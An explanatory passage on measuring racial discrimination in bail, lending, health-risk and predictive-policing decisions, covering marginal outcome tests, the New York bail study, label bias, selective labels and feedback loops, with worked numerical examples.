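The judge in the table fails Hull's test, as she should by his standard, because she releases white defendants with a 50% risk (those with two previous arrests) but detains black defendants with the same risk (those with four). Whether one sides with Canay and colleagues or with Hull depends on whether one thinks fairness means the same treatment for the same record or for the same risk. Hull's view is closer to the idea of a double standard that the other statistical tests use.

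Hull calls any failure of the test "racial bias", which goes too far. The cause may be a different threshold for each race, as in Becker's theory, a false belief about risk, or a goal outside the judge's official task. Hull groups the last two under "biased beliefs". The judge in the table has no false beliefs about risk and no racial preference. The Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the paper is more careful and gives systematic mistakes as a possible cause of unequal margins.

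Hull also objects that the rival definition requires an analyst to decide what counts as the judge's information. A judge might forget to ask some useful questions but predict accurately from the answers she gets and apply one threshold to everyone. If the analyst counts the unasked questions as part of what she knew, her threshold seems to vary from person to person, and Canay and colleagues' condition fails. She passes Hull's test, which seems the better result if the question is whether she is fair rather than whether she is competent.

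If a judge ranks defendants accurately, each additional defendant released should be riskier than the last. Hull also proves the converse, that if risk keeps rising within each race, the judge's decisions are indistinguishable from accurate predictions with one threshold per race. If risk doesn't keep rising, a preference for one race can't fully explain the decisions. The marginal black defendants in Miami and Philadelphia were safer than the average black defendant released, so by this reasoning those judges either misjudged risk or pursued some other goal. This fits the stereotype explanation better than it fits simple hostility.

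For an algorithm that releases everyone below a cut-off, the marginal test amounts to checking that its scores are calibrated at the cut-off.

### New York: comparing people who would behave the same way

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, asked instead whether judges are equally likely to release white and black defendants who would behave the same way after release. They counted a missed court date or a new arrest as misconduct. Their data covered 595,186 cases and 268 judges in New York City between 2008 and 2013.

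Nobody knows how detained defendants would have behaved, so the comparison seems impossible. The researchers noticed that they didn't need to know this for each person. They needed only the average risk of misconduct in each group, and the variation between judges could provide it:

1. Calculate each judge's release rate for each race, and the misconduct rate among the people that judge released.
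2. Plot one against the other. More lenient judges tend to have higher misconduct rates.
3. Extend the curve to an imaginary judge who releases everybody. Because assignment is close to random, that judge's misconduct rate would be the average risk of the whole group.
4. Use the average risk to work out release rates separately for people who would commit misconduct and people who would not.

The last step is simple division. Among people who would commit no misconduct,

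release rate = share of the group released without misconduct / (1 − average risk),

and among people who would commit misconduct,

release rate = share of the group released with misconduct / average risk.

The published averages are enough to follow the calculation roughly:

| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 76.7% | 69.5% |
| Released without misconduct | 56.3% | 46.4% |
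| Released with misconduct | 20.4% | 23.1% |
| Estimated average risk | 34.6% | 43.6% |
| Release rate among those who would commit no misconduct | 86% | 82% |
| Release rate among those who would commit misconduct | 59% | 53% |

Black defendants are less likely to be released in both of the last two rows. Averaging the two gaps, weighted by how common each kind of defendant is, gives about 4.7 points of the total 7.2-point gap. Arnold and colleagues also adjusted for the court and the time of the hearing, which reduced the total gap to 6.8 points. Of that, 4.2 points (62%) remained between defendants with the same potential for misconduct. The rest reflected the higher average risk among black defendants.

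The third step is the most open to doubt, because no judge released everybody. The researchers tried three ways of extending the curve and reported the one that gave the smallest disparity. The other two put the share at 79%. It is fairly reassuring that, to remove the disparity altogether, average risk would have to be 17 points higher among black defendants than among white ones, a gap almost twice the largest estimate.

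New York law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court. The researchers found a similar disparity when they ignored new arrests, which also eases the worry that biased policing produced the result. If police were quicker to rearrest black defendants, the main estimate would be too low. Controlling for criminal history and type of charge reduced the disparity from 4.2 points to 3.5, because judges had relied on those facts in ways that contributed to it.

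### Passing one test and failing the other

Policy 1 would do very badly on the New York measure. Approval rates differ by 40 points between the groups, and with the same weighting, the gap between applicants who would behave alike is 34 points. Yet the lender uses the same threshold for both groups, so it would pass a perfect marginal outcome test.

The New York measure is an average of the gaps in the two error rates, so the problem of unequal error rates applies here too. The measure includes accurate statistical discrimination, which the outcome test is designed to exclude.

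The opposite problem can arise when officials ignore individual risk. Hull describes Feigenberg and Miller's finding that Texas troopers seemed to search drivers almost at random, except that they searched minority drivers more. Suppose 10% of drivers in each of two groups carry contraband, and troopers search 4% of one group and 8% of the other, chosen at random. Every search has a 10% chance of success, so the marginal rates are equal and the troopers pass the test. Yet innocent drivers in the second group are twice as likely to be searched, even though both groups pose the same risk.

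The 62% figure for New York is therefore a measure of disparate impact, as Arnold and colleagues describe it, rather than the share of the gap that comes from a double standard. They accept that such a finding might not be enough to win a case.

### Splitting the New York disparity

To find out what caused the disparity, the researchers built a model of how judges decide. Each judge sees a noisy signal of whether a defendant will commit misconduct, combines it with the average misconduct rate for the defendant's race, and compares the resulting risk estimate with a threshold that may differ by race. Judges can also differ in how well they read the signals.

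The model's estimates indicated both kinds of discrimination. An estimated 65% of marginal white defendants and 58% of marginal black defendants would commit misconduct, so judges were stricter with black defendants, though this gap is only just statistically distinguishable from zero. Average risk was an estimated 5 points higher among black defendants, which an accurate judge would take into account, and judges' signals about them were estimated to be about 30% less precise.

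These causes don't add up neatly to the total, because they pull in different directions:

| Simulated change | Disparity against black defendants |
|---|---|
| None | 4.7 points |
| Remove racial bias, mostly by releasing more black defendants | −4.2 points |
| Remove racial bias, mostly by releasing fewer white defendants | −0.6 points |
| Remove racial bias and make black defendants' signals as precise | 3.9 points |
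| Remove racial bias and make white defendants' signals as imprecise | 6.2 points |

A negative number means a disparity against white defendants. The noisy signals cause the reversal by pulling a judge's estimates toward the group average, as thin credit files do for a lender. In New York that average was below the threshold for detention, so the noisy signals led judges to release more black defendants, including some who would commit misconduct.

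This split is less secure than the 4.2 points. The model gives each judge one threshold per race, much the same restriction that Canay and colleagues say an outcome test needs. They add that no one can tell from the overall disparity which mechanism is at work without assumptions like these. Anyone who rejects the assumptions can still accept that the disparity exists, but not the explanation of its cause.

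The simulations also show why no reform could satisfy everyone. The researchers simulated quotas that forced each judge to adjust release rates by race until the estimated disparity disappeared. The quotas almost eliminated the disparity between defendants who would behave alike, but left a racial gap of 1 to 4 points at the margin. The researchers left open whether such quotas, which classify defendants by race, would be legal.

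The same researchers extended the method to algorithms in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (2021). An algorithm's recommendation is known for every defendant, but we don't know how those whom judges detained would have behaved if released. The variation between judges can fill that gap too. According to Hull, the method can estimate both the disparity between people who would behave alike and any failure of calibration.

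### When judges can override a score

A court can adopt a calibrated score with a single cut-off and still leave the final decision to judges, in which case fairness depends on their overrides as well as the score. In New York, for example, judges received a release recommendation based on a six-item checklist but were free to ignore it.

Suppose the score in the running example equals each defendant's true risk and recommends detention at 40% or above. Judges follow the recommendation for everyone in A. In B, they also detain 100 of the 200 people who score 30%.

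| | Judges follow the score | Judges override it in B |
|---|---|---|
| Released in A | 70% | 70% |
| Released in B | 30% | 20% |
| Rearrested among those released in A | 18.6% | 18.6% |
| Rearrested among those released in B | 23.3% | 20% |

Among people who scored 30%, judges released everyone in group A and half of group B. An audit of the score wouldn't reveal this difference, because the score hasn't changed. Nor would an outcome test on the averages, because the people released in B still get rearrested more often than those released in A. But the court has everyone's score on file, so an auditor can detect the difference by comparing people who scored the same.

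The judges might answer that they saw something the score left out. Rearrest rates among the people they released can test this. Suppose the 200 people in B who scored 30% were really 100 with a 10% risk and 100 with a 50% risk, and the judges detained the higher-risk 100. Only 10% of the people they released at that score would then be rearrested. If the rate were still 30%, the overrides would have added no information and only kept more of B in jail. Even useful overrides could be unfair if the judges never looked for the same warning signs in A.

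Some evidence suggests that what judges notice often misleads them. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, studied an algorithm that predicted risk without using race. As Arnold, Dobbie and Yang describe it, the paper found that following the algorithm could reduce crime, the number of people in jail and racial disparities at the same time. It also suggested that factors missing from the records, such as a defendant's demeanour or the judge's own mood, led judges into mistakes more than they helped. The predicted reductions assume that judges follow the algorithm, so every override could make them smaller.

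The evidence on judges' experience is mixed, so it does not clearly support restricting overrides to experienced judges. In Miami and Philadelphia, the least experienced judges showed the most racial bias. In New York, newly appointed judges showed less racial bias than their colleagues but were worse at telling which defendants were risky.

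## When the recorded outcome is biased or missing

Researchers judged the bail decisions in Miami and New York by new arrests and missed court dates because those are the outcomes courts record. A lender records defaults, but only for people who got loans. Nearly every test described so far depends on records like these and can give wrong results if outcomes are recorded incorrectly or not at all. Corbett-Davies and Goel consider biased records perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair machine learning.

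### Equal offending, unequal arrests

Label bias means that the recorded outcome differs from the real one in ways that vary by group. For example, a court wants to know who will commit a crime, but its data record only arrests.

In an example separate from the main one, two groups of 1,000 defendants offend equally often. Each group has 250 people at each of four levels of risk, and nobody commits more than one offence. Police arrest a quarter of the offenders in group A and half of those in group B. A model trained on arrests gives everyone a score equal to their chance of arrest, and a judge detains anyone who scores 20% or more.

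| Chance of offending | Score in A | Decision in A | Score in B | Decision in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | Release | 10% | Release |
| 40% | 10% | Release | 20% | Detain |
| 60% | 15% | Release | 30% | Detain |
| 80% | 20% | Detain | 40% | Detain |

Although the scores are perfectly calibrated to arrests and the cut-off is the same for everyone, the judge detains members of B if their chance of offending is at least 40%, but members of A only if it is at least 80%. In general, if police arrest a share *a* of a group's offenders, a cut-off of *t* on the chance of arrest is equivalent to a cut-off of *t*/*a* on the chance of offending, so doubling *a* halves the group's threshold for offending.

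The tests for a double standard don't detect this either. Of the released defendants, 40% in group A offend, compared with 20% in group B, but police rearrest 10% in each group, so the outcome test finds no double standard. Risk-adjusted regression also finds none if the analyst estimates risk from arrests.

A fairer score would fail the calibration check. Suppose a model ignored group and gave the same score to everyone with the same chance of offending, with a 40% chance scored as 15%. Any single cut-off would then treat equally dangerous people alike. But of the people who scored 15%, police would arrest 10% in group A and 20% in group B, so an auditor would report that the score underestimated group B's risk. Adding group membership to the model, the remedy for women's COMPAS scores, would restore the double standard by giving people in B higher scores than equally dangerous people in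 A.

That remedy does work when the biased record is an input and the outcome is recorded accurately. If police arrest black drug sellers more readily than white ones, a past drug arrest is weaker evidence of a black defendant's conduct than of a white defendant's. Corbett-Davies and Goel explain that a model that includes race can learn to give such arrests less weight, provided that it predicts an outcome that police record evenly.

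### Which offences do police record evenly?

Drug arrests are among the worst records to use. Corbett-Davies and Goel cite evidence that minorities who commit drug crimes are substantially more likely to be arrested than white people who commit the same crimes. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, mention two studies that link such gaps to where police work. One found that concentrating police in certain parts of Seattle led to higher arrest rates for black people delivering drugs than for white people doing the same. The other measured speeding from mobile phone movements and found that the number of tickets varied between neighbourhoods even after adjusting for actual speeding.

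Many researchers prefer to predict arrests for violent crime because police have less discretion over whether to make these arrests, and the racial mix of the people arrested roughly matches the mix that victims describe. Some studies even find that white offenders are more likely than black offenders to be arrested for robbery and assault.

*On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) examines this argument using about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 US states reported to the FBI between 2007 and 2016. Within a state, police arrested black and white offenders at similar rates for murder and rape, but generally arrested white offenders at higher rates for robbery and assault. Most of that difference arose because arrest rates were lower in places where more of the offenders were black. Police may put less effort into investigating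 minor violence against black victims, or people who distrust the police may be less willing to cooperate.

This bias would make scores too low for black defendants, the opposite of the bias in the invented example. But Fogliato and colleagues found that the estimated effect of race changed direction depending on which crimes they analysed, so nobody should correct scores by a single racial factor. Arrest rates also varied widely by place and type of offence. A score trained on arrests for violent offences could severely underestimate the danger from some people, such as sex offenders. Police data also don't include crimes that nobody reported.

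Violent arrests still seem a better choice of outcome than drug arrests, but they don't necessarily bring the groups' scores closer together. In ProPublica's original data, the rearrest rate for any crime was 1.3 times as high for black defendants as for white ones. For violent crime, Corbett-Davies and Goel give rates of 21% and 12%, a ratio of nearly 1.8.

Biased records are less of a problem for lenders, because the event they record, a missed payment, is the one they care about. Default records could still be biased if a lender gave late borrowers in one group more time to catch up before recording a default.

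### A health score that predicted cost

The clearest measured case of label bias comes from medicine, where researchers could compare the recorded outcome with the real one. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial score that a large hospital used to choose patients for an extra-care programme. By industry estimates, health systems apply such tools to about 200 million Americans a year. A high score helps the patient here, because the hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

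The programme was for people with complex health needs, but the score predicted how much a patient's care would cost. The researchers compared 6,079 black patients with 43,539 white ones.

| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Cost the following year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost the following year, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

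The score was well calibrated to cost but badly to illness. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an accurate forecast of cost made them look healthier than they were. Leaving race out of the model, as the developer had done, didn't prevent this. As reasons for the lower costs, Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients find it harder to get to a doctor even when they have insurance, and that some black patients trust the health system less or get worse treatment from it.

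The number of diagnosed conditions may be biased too, since people who rarely see a doctor get fewer diagnoses. But at the same score, black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse results on other laboratory measures.

To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The black share of those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This is the study's most quoted result, but it relies on patients' later health, which can't be known when the score is calculated. New models that the researchers trained on different outcomes give a more realistic comparison. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted cost and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions.

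A hospital that only wanted to find expensive patients had a reason to prefer the cost score, because the patients it ranked highest went on to account for 16.5% of all costs, compared with 12.1% for those ranked highest by the illness model. Obermeyer and colleagues reply that such programmes mainly prevent medical crises and don't reduce costs across the board. If they are right, illness is the better target even for a hospital with no interest in racial equality.

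Doctors did little to correct the score. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were black, compared with 18.3% if patients had been chosen at random among people with the same scores. Enrolling the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions would have raised the share to 29.2%.

Designers may be able to spot such a problem before they choose an outcome. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tests a measure called AEquity, which compares how models learn from each group's data. Among high-risk patients, the measure differed clearly between black and white patients when the outcome was cost, but not significantly when it was chronic conditions.

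### When more information makes a score worse

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that giving a model all the available information can be a mistake when labels are biased, even though Policy 3 was unfair because the lender ignored information.

Consider two defendants with two past arrests each. One lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood, where half of all offences lead to an arrest, and the other lives in a neighbourhood where a quarter do. Two arrests therefore suggest about four offences by the first defendant and about eight by the second. Suppose that, on that basis, the first has a 40% chance of offending again and the second a 60% chance. At those arrest rates, their chances of another arrest are 20% and 15%, respectively.

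If the two kinds of defendant are equally common, a model that uses only past arrests gives both a risk of 17.5%. Adding the neighbourhood makes the model better at predicting arrests, but a judge who detains defendants with a predicted risk above 18% would now detain the less dangerous defendant and release the more dangerous one.

The theorem compares a score based on features X with a score s that also uses an extra feature. If both predict the recorded outcome and Y is the real one, adding the feature changes the average squared error on Y by

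E[Var(s | X)] − 2 E[Cov(s, Y | X)].

The variance measures how far the new feature spreads the scores of otherwise similar people. The covariance measures how well that spread matches their real behaviour. If the feature moves scores in the wrong direction, the covariance is negative and the error must rise. For simple models, this leads to a rule of thumb for leaving out a feature if, among otherwise similar people, it is linked to more recorded outcomes but fewer real ones, or the reverse. A feature that moves scores in the right direction can also raise the error if the spread matches real behaviour weakly enough.

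The rule is hard to apply because it depends on the outcome that nobody recorded. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used 25,918 felony cases from a large US county, but they had to simulate who actually offended. Leaving out the neighbourhood made predictions of offending better if they assumed that people in heavily policed areas offended less than others of the same age and arrest record, and worse if they assumed that those people offended sufficiently more. The county's data couldn't show which assumption was true.

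A synthetic version of the hospital data, which included patients' health, provided firmer evidence. Two models were trained to predict cost. One used 150 variables, and the other used only 128, leaving out past spending and demographics. The smaller model found more of the patients who turned out to be seriously ill and enrolled more black patients, whatever the size of the programme.

More information is still better if the errors in the records are random and unrelated to the features. A designer therefore needs to know something about how the records were produced before choosing which features to include in the model.

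### Outcomes that nobody sees

Selective labels, where the outcome is missing after one of the two decisions, are common well beyond loans, bail and police searches. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) also lists examples from hiring, child welfare and medical testing. As *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains, a model trained on released defendants estimates the risk of someone whom a judge has already decided to release:

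Pr(Y = 1 | X, D = 0) instead of Pr(Y = 1 | X).

As with the New York frisks, the default rate among approved borrowers differs from the rate among all applicants with the same score if the decision makers noticed something that isn't in the records. Suppose a lender's score predicts a 40% risk of default for 100 applicants in each of two groups, A and B. In each group, half the applicants have a 20% risk and half have a 60% risk, so the score is calibrated. In A, loan officers know the local employers, so they can pick out the 50 safer applicants and approve only those. In B, they can't tell who is safer, so they approve 50 at random. An auditor would find that borrowers with the same score defaulted 20% of the time in A and 40% in B, and might wrongly conclude that the score favoured B.

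Missing outcomes also distort error rates. Suppose the lender from the running example has been following policy 1 and wants to estimate the false positive rates it would have if it refused everyone with a risk of 20% or more. Using only its past borrowers, it would calculate rates of 37% in A and 61% in B. These are lower than the real rates of 49% and 83% because its records leave out the applicants it has already been refusing who would have repaid.

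When an outcome is missing, some analysts assume that nothing happened. If 10% of drivers in each of two groups carry contraband, and police search 5% of one group and 10% of the other at random, they will find it on 0.5% of the first group and 1% of the second. A model that counts every unsearched driver as innocent will rate the second group as twice as risky. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) identifies this as one of two ways biased decisions produce a biased algorithm. The other is to train the algorithm to predict the official's decision.

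A model trained only on searched drivers may have the opposite bias. If officers search one group on weaker suspicion, those searches find contraband less often, and the model may rate the group as safer than it is.

Lenders can also correct a score that underestimates a group's risk more easily than one that overestimates it. They see the defaults on loans they make, but they never see whether the applicants they refused would have repaid.

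### Filling in the missing outcomes

Differences between decision makers can supply some of the missing outcomes. The New York bail study used differences between judges to extrapolate to an imaginary judge who releases everyone. An auditor can also test a score without this extrapolation, by comparing its choices with a stricter judge's. In the earlier bail example, the lenient judge released 700 members of B, whose outcomes are known. Suppose a stricter judge with the same mix of cases released 300, and police rearrested 100 of them. The auditor uses the score to pick the safest 300 of the lenient judge's 700. If police rearrested only 70 of those, the score did better than the stricter judge at choosing whom to release.

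Court records can't show what would happen if a court released people whom even the most lenient judge detains. New Hampshire, for example, may deny release to anyone arrested for murder. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* proposes using the experts' agreement in such cases as a substitute for the missing outcome. This is sensible if the experts agree because they know something relevant, but it also copies any prejudice they share.

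Other data can sometimes substitute for a missing outcome. Blattner and Nelson used rejected applicants' other debts, and ProPublica followed defendants for their first two years out of jail. Neither measure is quite the outcome the lender or judge wanted to predict. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that time in jail may itself make someone more likely to offend.

Another approach is to calculate the best and worst cases. Under policy 1, the lender refuses 300 members of A and 700 members of B. The false positive rate is zero in both groups if all of them would have defaulted, and 34% in A and 75% in B if all of them would have repaid. These ranges overlap, so analysts can't tell from the records alone which group has the higher rate. They can narrow the ranges with assumptions, such as a limit on how far the refused applicants differ from similar borrowers, but the result then depends on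 those assumptions being right. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) studies what such incomplete data can reveal about the best available trade-offs between accuracy and fairness.

The most direct remedy is to approve some refused applicants at random. If the lender did this for a tenth of them, it would make 30 extra loans in A and 70 in B, and lose about $90,000. With typical results, it could estimate the false positive rate at between 12% and 24% in A and between 48% and 62% in B. These estimates are precise enough to show that the rate is higher in B. The lender could save money by choosing only the refused applicants closest to the cut-off, but it would learn nothing about the other refused applicants.

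Releasing defendants at random is harder to justify than approving loans at random, because a mistake may harm a crime victim. Random searches would burden innocent drivers, and even a loan can hurt a borrower who defaults. None of these remedies corrects label bias. A court that released every defendant would learn who was rearrested but not who had reoffended.

### Patrols that create their own records

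When police departments use software to decide where to patrol, their crime data can be both biased and incomplete. Officers find crime only where they patrol, and the software then treats what they found as evidence of where crime happens.

Kristian Lum and William Isaac used a 2016 simulation of Oakland, California, to show how biased police records could distort crime predictions. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) reports that Lum and Isaac gave PredPol, a commercial system, the city's records of drug crime, and used public health data to estimate where drug users lived. As the simulated police found more crime in the places they patrolled, the predictions moved further from the true pattern and kept sending officers back to the same neighbourhoods. A department that checked such predictions against its own records could still find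 them accurate.

Ensign and colleagues proved that a simple version of the process always produces a runaway feedback loop. Their model has one officer, two areas, and an urn with a ball for each recorded crime, coloured by area. Each day the officer draws a ball, patrols the area it represents and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, they add another ball of the same colour.

If both areas have the same crime rate, the system never learns this. When it starts with one ball of each colour, the long-run share of patrols in either area is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%.

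Now suppose an officer finds crime on 10% of visits to area A and 11% of visits to area B. If A has a share x of the balls, its expected share of new balls is

10x / (10x + 11(1 − x)).

A's share of the new balls is always smaller than its current share, x, unless x is 0 or 1. From an even split, A gets 47.6% of the new balls, which matches its true share of crime. But A's lower share then leads to fewer patrols and fewer discoveries, so its share keeps falling and, in the long run, all the patrols go to B.

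Crimes that residents report themselves weaken the loop, because they don't depend on where officers go. Using the formula that Ensign and colleagues derive, and assuming that residents' reports match the true crime rates, A's share of patrols would be:

| Weight given to residents' reports | Long-run share of patrols in A |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| 10% | 37.6% |
| 50% | 46.4% |
| 100% | 47.6% |

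The runaway result is therefore most worrying for offences that residents seldom report, such as drug use. The distortion could be small for burglary, though reports are also biased if people in some areas avoid the police. The model also leaves out deterrence. If patrols prevent crime, officers may find less of it in the places they visit most, which would slow the feedback loop.

The researchers propose counting a smaller share of the crimes officers discover in areas that get more patrols. If A gets 80% of the patrols, the system records 20% of the crimes officers find there and 80% of those they find in B. This cancels out the effect of the patrols, so the urn settles at the true shares of crime. A department could do this without changing the prediction software, but it would have to record which crimes its officers discovered and which residents reported.
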